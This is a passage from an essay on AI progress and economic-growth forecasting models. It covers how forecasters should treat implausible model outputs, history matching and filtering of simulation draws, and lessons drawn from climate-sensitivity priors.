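Some of Roodman's other fits fail more obviously. When he applied the equation to output per person, the median simulated history exploded before 6600 BCE. When he started the series a million years ago, about 98% of simulated histories never took off at all. He preferred the version that starts in 10,000 BCE, in which most real values lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. That version fits history closely overall but describes recent decades badly, and those decades matter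 most for forecasting the next few.

### Acemoglu's small effect

Cautious forecasts rarely produce anything physically absurd, but they can give too little probability to things that then happen. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 2% to US output over ten years. His core calculation multiplies the share of the economy made up of tasks AI takes over (about 4.6%) by the cost savings on those tasks (about 14%), which gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%.

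The result depends heavily on those two inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Acemoglu's figures imply less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over a decade. Neither figure is a distribution, so the published estimates don't show how improbable a gain of 5% would be.

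US growth statistics can't settle the matter soon, because an extra 0.2 percentage points a year is well within normal year-to-year variation. Investment and revenue provide an earlier test.

US output is about $30 trillion a year, so a 2% gain would be worth $600 billion a year at the end of the decade. The large cloud companies are spending that much on equipment in 2026 alone. AI chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so the companies would have to keep spending heavily to maintain their capacity. But they sell to the whole world, and some of the equipment has nothing to do with AI. If every country gained 2%, the benefit would be about $2.4 trillion a year. Spending $600 billion a year to obtain it could make sense, but only if AI companies captured at least a quarter of it.

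Acemoglu's estimate is therefore compatible with the investment, but it implies that investors will probably lose a lot of money, as many railway investors did in the 1840s. GATE's default run implies that investors should have spent 60 times as much. A forecaster who trusts investors has a reason to doubt both results, though investors' opinions are weak evidence about a technology this new.

Revenue is a better guide to present benefits, because customers seldom keep paying for something worth less to them than its price. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $30 billion a year, roughly four times as much as a year earlier. That was small enough to be consistent with Acemoglu's estimate of a total US gain below 2% by 2034. If their revenue only tripled each year after that, it would pass $600 billion in 2028. This would not disprove the estimate by itself,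 since part of the revenue would come from outside the United States and part would replace spending on other software, but it would make the estimate very hard to defend.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give bottlenecks a much larger role than GATE does. They call the tasks in their model weak links, because total output can't rise far above what the scarcest task allows. Their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, is 0.3, while GATE's default corresponds to 0.61.

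The choice of elasticity greatly affects the predicted gain in output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of US output, with everything else unchanged, total output would rise by only 18%. The same formula gives a rise of 87% with GATE's default elasticity.

For software alone, about 2% of the economy, their elasticity implies that infinite productivity would bring a gain of less than 1%, or roughly $260 billion a year for the United States. That is less than half of what the cloud companies are spending on equipment in 2026. Investors who accepted that elasticity would need AI to do much more than write software, or to sell very well abroad.

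The full model adds a feedback loop. Output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti run it with two sets of inputs:

| | AI continues past automation | The whole economy automates like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain of machines over people at the same task | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
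| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Almost 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | Not in the main version | Around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The faster version does not match the record. The simulation starts in 2020, and US income per person has grown far more slowly than 4.2% a year since then. Jones and Tonetti chose this version as an extreme case, so the mismatch is weak evidence about their main forecast. But 2060 can't be read as a date for the real economy unless the start of the acceleration is moved first.

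The slower version matches current growth but makes few other predictions that anyone can test now. It fixes investment at 20% of output and doesn't separate AI from other machines. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in the model is particularly about AI. The model makes no prediction about a $600 billion investment boom, and a forecaster can't count that as a success.

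Critics also dispute the speed of automation. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks AI will take over tasks much earlier than Jones assumes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Both could be right about the mechanism while disagreeing about when growth will accelerate.

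Estimates of how much machines have gained on people depend heavily on the assumed rate of automation. To measure how quickly machines took over tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge what share of each task was automated in each period. When they halved that rate of automation, the estimated yearly gain of machines over people in private business fell from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1. We can't tell from two calibrations how likely either figure is.

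The long-run result depends on how strongly research and automation reinforce each other. Jones and Tonetti combine these effects into one number, Φ. In the version of their model where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, income eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at this rate, where *n* is population growth:

Φ × *n* ÷ (1 − Φ)

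The slower calibration has a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1%, which gives eventual growth of 19% a year. That is a high long-run forecast for a model known for its caution, and Φ is just below 1, the threshold for explosive growth. If a forecaster gave Φ a normal distribution with mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.1, about 31% of draws would be above the threshold.

Most of those explosions would be far in the future. Jones and Tonetti approximate the wait as 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate). At 2% initial growth, a draw with a Φ of 1.15 would take more than 300 years to explode. A check that counted every explosive draw as a failure would reject nearly a third of all draws, although hardly any of those rejected would look unusual before 2100.

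Whether people will always be needed for some tasks matters even more in the long run. In the slower calibration, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task, but falls to about 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks always need people. The simulated paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so forecasters cannot choose between them by comparing them with today's economy.

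## Whether an implausible output should change the model

When a growth model has a quarter of world output going into AI in 2025, or infinite income in 2060, the modeller can change the model or leave it alone. The argument for changing it has four steps:

1. The model makes some outcome likely.
2. That outcome is in fact very unlikely.
3. So at least one input or equation is wrong.
4. So the forecast should change.

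Any of these steps can fail.

### Does the model imply the outcome?

An implausible output sometimes means that only the code needs to change. The published AI 2027 code implied that AI had slowed research down in 2022, but the equation Lifland had meant to use cannot give that result. Modellers should fix a bug like this, but it gives them no reason to rethink their beliefs about AI. A strange result from a single run is also weak evidence against a model, because other inputs that the modeller finds just as reasonable might not produce it.

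The implausible outcome also has to occur in draws that affect the forecast. Suppose one draw in ten contains a training run that nobody could pay for, and AGI arrives after 2080 in all of those draws. Delaying AGI further in them would not change the chance of AGI by 2035.

### Is the outcome really unlikely?

Forecasters have recently been poor judges of what rate of AI progress is implausibly fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

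| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
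| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Not yet large (most forecasters) | Not yet large |

None of these outcomes broke a mathematical, physical or resource limit, and none required people to act against their own interests. A constraint based on expert judgement would have rejected several of them. Suppose a model built in 2025 had AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 in half of its draws. Todd, who was more bullish than most, put the chance at 7%. The model would have failed a check against his estimate because its probability was about seven times as high, but AI did then solve one of the problems.

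Resource limits are safe to use only if they describe what factories and power stations can supply. A limit based on what forecasters expect people to spend is still expert judgement, which can be wrong. Superforecasters, for instance, expected training runs to cost less than they soon did.

People can also judge surprise on the wrong scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd admits to having treated the first rise more like one from 10% to 12%. A draw can therefore look absurd to someone thinking in percentage points even though it is ordinary when measured in doublings.

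These results don't make every fast draw credible. Most forecasters were right about GDP and employment, so the results don't weaken the limit on growth in 2027. The misses are also related, because one wrong guess about a trend can make many forecasts too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

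The record of the *AI 2027* scenario is a good reason to keep draws that violate expert judgement and report the violations. Many readers found the scenario absurd. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario was too fast, yet Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts.

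### Does a false output spoil the forecast?

Every model leaves things out, so it will be wrong about something. Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation*, point out that inputs that fail to match one quantity may still predict another well, because a model can describe some parts of the world better than others. They also warn that inputs that match the past may predict the future badly.

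Some models are meant to hold only over a limited range. The AI Futures Project defended its superexponential curve by saying that it had to work only up to the target horizon. This is a fair answer to the complaint about infinity, but it doesn't explain why the target itself hardly matters.

A modeller can test this kind of defence by changing the faulty part and seeing whether the forecast moves. In the invented forecast, capping spending left the median unchanged, so the unlimited spending was harmless for anyone interested only in the median. But the cap also delayed the 90th percentile by two and a half years, which makes the fault serious for anyone interested in late arrival.

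Other models make conditional forecasts. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a reader who expects a slowdown can find 2027 too early without faulting the model. GATE's growth forecast for 2027 is also much less strange given the model's enormous investment in 2025, and Potlogea and Ho can still use the model to study how bottlenecks affect growth even if that condition is false.

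But a condition can also protect a model from all evidence. Once the condition proves false, as GATE's condition on investment did within a year, the model no longer forecasts the actual economy. A modeller who still wants a date or a growth rate has to change the model.

### Should the forecast change?

After adding three optional settings that slow GATE down, Potlogea and Ho worried that adding further bottlenecks would mean "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome". No model can include every bottleneck, so a modeller can always find another believable one to add, and can stop when the growth rate looks right. GATE also leaves out mechanisms that would make growth faster, so adding only bottlenecks because growth looked too high would bias the result, even if each bottleneck is real. Modellers can ask whether they would have added the same bottleneck if growth had come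 out at 5%.

Another danger is using the same data twice, first to shape the prior and then to update it. In *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* (2018, first circulated in 2006), Annan and Hargreaves warn that this makes researchers overconfident.

Suppose a forecaster believes that time horizons double every 6 months, with a standard deviation of 2 months, and then sees a measurement of 4 months with a standard error of 1 month. If both are bell curves, combining them gives 4.4 months with a standard deviation of 0.89. Using the measurement a second time gives 4.2 months with a standard deviation of 0.67, which reduces the uncertainty by a quarter without any new information.

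AI forecasters could easily make this mistake. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, partly because of METR's new measurements. That revision was sensible, but anyone who then discarded the draws that miss those measurements would be counting the measurements twice.

### Five repairs

If the argument survives these objections, the right repair depends on the cause of the failure.

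| Repair | Cause it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| New input range | The modeller no longer believes the original guess | Excluding values that later prove correct |
| Correlated inputs | Draws combine values that rarely occur together | The correlation is another guess |
| Changed equation | The model lacks a mechanism | Adding only mechanisms that move the forecast the desired way |
| Filtering | Some draws miss an observation | Few draws remain, all from an unlikely region |
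| Adjusted output | The modeller knows of an omission but can't model it | The events in a draw no longer explain its date |

Narrowing a range is the easiest repair and often the worst. It would have nearly excluded the correct values in the boarding school outbreak.

Correlating inputs can make absurd combinations rare without changing any input's range. For example, if AI investment and the number of AI researchers are independent, about 100 draws in 10,000 will put investment in its lowest tenth and the number of researchers in its highest tenth. If both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, only about 7 will.

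Changing an equation is a suitable fix when a model produces an implausible result such as a training run that nobody can afford. Lifland and colleagues made a larger change in August 2026, when they stopped relying on time horizons alone to estimate when coding would be automated, partly because nobody knew which horizon would be enough. Tuning the required horizon until the date looked right would have been quicker, but it would have hidden that uncertainty.

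Adjusting the output, as Halstead did with takeoff lengths, is reasonable when the modeller publishes the original result beside it.

### Filtering by history matching

With filtering, the modeller doesn't have to decide which input caused the implausible output, and every surviving draw is still a complete future that follows from the model's equations. The difficulty is deciding how closely a draw has to match an observation.

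Oil engineers have long adjusted models of underground reservoirs until they reproduce the recorded flow and pressure, and they call this history matching. Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2014), in *Galaxy Formation*, describe a version that searches for all acceptable inputs instead of a single good set. For each set of inputs *x*, it calculates an implausibility:

*I*(*x*) = |*z* − *f*(*x*)| ÷ √(*V*₁ + *V*₂)

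Here *z* is the observation and *f*(*x*) is the model's output. *V*₁ is the variance of the measurement error, and *V*₂ is the variance of the model discrepancy, the error that would remain even with the best possible inputs. (Slow models need a third variance, because researchers replace most runs with a fast statistical approximation.)

Researchers usually discard inputs with an implausibility above 3. Andrianakis and colleagues justify this cutoff with Pukelsheim's rule, a theorem that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. If the errors have such a distribution, a cutoff of 3 will wrongly discard good inputs at most 5% of the time for each observation.

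Vernon and colleagues applied the method to Galform, a simulation of how galaxies form, which has 17 uncertain inputs and takes about 20 hours to run. None of the first 993 runs matched the observed numbers of bright and faint galaxies. The researchers discarded the implausible inputs, reran the simulation in the remaining region, and repeated this several times. The final region covered 0.039% of the original space, and 306 of the runs in it passed a stricter cutoff of 2.5. These matched the observations better than any the cosmologists had found before.

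Ruling out over 99.9% of Galform's parameter space was not a problem, because the original ranges only marked where to search. But an AI forecaster's input distributions represent the forecaster's beliefs, so if 96% of draws fail, most of those beliefs were wrong.

History matching can also reject a model completely, by ruling out every set of input values. Vernon and colleagues treat that result as a strong warning that something is wrong with the model or the data. Ordinary Bayesian fitting, by contrast, always returns a best answer, however poor the fit.

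The model discrepancy is the hardest part to choose. *Uncertainty quantification of dynamic earthquake rupture simulations* warns that leaving it out makes predictions overconfident. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* starts with a cautious discrepancy of 15% of the output in either direction and refines it later. If no inputs match, Andrianakis and colleagues suggest increasing the discrepancy until some do. A model that needs a very large discrepancy is inadequate. The chosen discrepancy should be public, because a modeller can make any model pass the check by setting it large enough.

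The implausibility measure would keep a much wider range of draws than the filter behind the February 2027 forecast, which kept only those with an AI-driven acceleration near 1.7. If METR's evidence gives an 80% interval of 1.24 to 2.6 for the acceleration, and the excess over 1 is lognormal, a draw with an acceleration of 1.25 has an implausibility of only 1.4. Even with no allowance for model discrepancy, a cutoff of 3 would keep every draw with an acceleration from about 1.08 to far above 1.7.

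That is too lenient for a forecast, because it gives a draw at 1.1 the same weight as one at 1.7. Since the measurement is so noisy, weighting each draw by how well it fits the measurement is better than using either filter.

### Four hundred unlikely draws

If a forecaster runs 10,000 draws and keeps only the 4% that match an observation, the whole forecast is based on 400 draws. The standard error of a 50% probability rises from 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, and a 5% tail depends on about 20 draws. Running 250,000 draws would restore the original precision, since about 10,000 would match.

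Even with more draws, the ones that remain after filtering all come from a region that the forecaster thought unlikely and probably spent little time on. Suppose four independent inputs contribute equally to the speed of progress, and only the fastest 4% of draws match the observation. On average, each input in those draws is about 1.1 standard deviations above its median, near its 86th percentile. If the forecaster was badly wrong about one input and right about the other three, filtering still shifts all four inputs.

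When the inputs matter unequally, the filter shifts those that contribute most to the output's spread, whether or not they caused the error. If the error comes from a mechanism missing from the model, every sample that passes the filter gives a plausible output for the wrong reason. Comparing those samples with a separate measurement can reveal this, as a measurement of AI's research taste did for the November forecast.

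Forecasters should also avoid filtering on a limit that would only delay AGI in the real world, because filtering on it makes the forecast earlier, as it did in the invented example. Filtering is suitable for facts about the past, such as the fact that AGI has not yet been built. For most limits on the future, it is better to change the model's equations.

### What climate scientists learned from uniform priors

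Climate scientists had a similar dispute about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A 1979 report put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. By the mid-2000s, many new estimates gave more than a 5% chance that it was above 6°C.

Annan and Hargreaves blamed the priors and the habit of analysing each set of data alone. Researchers had often used a uniform prior, which makes every value in a range equally likely, and some said it represented a state of ignorance. But these priors implied things that hardly any climate scientist believed. A uniform prior from 0 to 20°C gives a 70% chance of a sensitivity above 6°C. Carbon dioxide and water vapour alone would cause about 2°C of warming, so this prior also gives a 90% chance that clouds add to the warming. With a range of 0 to 10°C, the chance of more than 6°C is still 40%, and the true value is more than twice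 as likely to lie outside the traditional range as inside it.

The data didn't correct the problem. Satellites measure how much extra heat the Earth loses for each degree of warming, and sensitivity is about 3.7 divided by that number. The measurement was 2.3, with a standard error of 0.7. Sensitivities of 20°C and 50°C both correspond to a number close to zero, so they fit the measurement about equally badly. A uniform prior therefore keeps adding probability as its upper limit rises. Applying Bayes' theorem to this measurement gives:

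| Upper limit of the prior | Chance above 6°C before the data | Chance above 6°C after the data | 95th percentile after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 40% | 7% | 7°C |
| 20°C | 70% | 14% | 12°C |
| 50°C | 88% | 23% | 34°C |

Annan and Hargreaves then tried a prior based on an older survey of experts. With the satellite data, it gave a 90% interval of 1.2 to 3.6°C. A prior with a deliberately exaggerated tail, including a 15% chance of more than 6°C, widened the interval only to 1.3 to 4.2°C.

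They also checked that evidence could still override this prior. When they replaced the real measurement with an invented one that pointed to about 9°C, the interval moved to 6.4 to 14.3°C. AI forecasters could run the same test after any repair by giving the model invented measurements of very fast or very slow progress and checking whether the forecast changes accordingly.

Uniform priors are not neutral in AI forecasting either. Suppose a forecaster thinks time horizons double every 2 to 12 months. If all doubling times in that range are equally likely, the chance of a doubling time below 4 months is 20%. The same range can be expressed as one to six doublings a year, and if all those rates are equally likely, the chance of a doubling time below 4 months is 60%.

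In *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) argued that people know too little about the climate to justify Bayesian probabilities. She suggested alternatives such as possibility theory, which keeps any hypothesis not known to be impossible. Much of her argument concerns collections of climate models, whose spread need not match real probabilities, but the satellite analysis didn't depend on such models. Her warning that a narrow range can give false comfort is stronger, because the range doesn't account for anything the analysis leaves out. For AI, though, possibility theory would keep nearly every date, which is little help to someone who has to plan.

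Rejecting one prior doesn't identify the right one. In a later paper, *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (2020), Annan and Hargreaves combined the same satellite measurement with three priors and got 95th percentiles of 3.2, 5.2 and 6.9°C. The 5.2°C figure came from a long-tailed prior that they found attractive, although it gives a 44% chance of a sensitivity above 6°C, more than the 40% they had criticised in the earlier paper. The long tail distorts the result less because its probability density keeps falling as sensitivity rises, so its total probability stays finite without an arbitrary upper limit.

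The choice of evidence can matter as much as the prior. In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, Marvel and Webb (2024) applied one simple model to two published sets of estimates for the last ice age and got 90% intervals for climate sensitivity of 1.2 to 3.7°C and 2.6 to 4.7°C.

### A procedure against motivated tuning

Marvel and Webb complain that earlier climate assessments often didn't show how experts had settled their disagreements. They want researchers to state their evidence, model and priors openly, and to collect priors from several experts. AI forecasters could go further and fix the order of their work:

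1. Write down every input distribution and list the data that influenced it.
2. Before running the model, write down each constraint, the tolerated share of violations and the allowance for model discrepancy. Include some constraints that only a model with very slow progress would violate.
3. Run the model and publish the unrepaired forecast. Give the share of violations among all draws and among the draws behind the headline figure.
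4. For each failure, name the suspected cause and choose the repair before looking at its effect on the date.
5. Make one repair at a time, and report the forecast before and after it. If the repair is a filter, also report how many draws remain.
6. Keep at least one observation out of the whole process and test the repaired model on it. If every existing observation has already influenced the inputs, record a prediction for the next one.

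Forecasters who have worked on a model for years already know roughly what it will produce, so writing the constraints before running it protects them less. They could ask a critic who expects a different date to write the constraints, and agree on those constraints before the next run.
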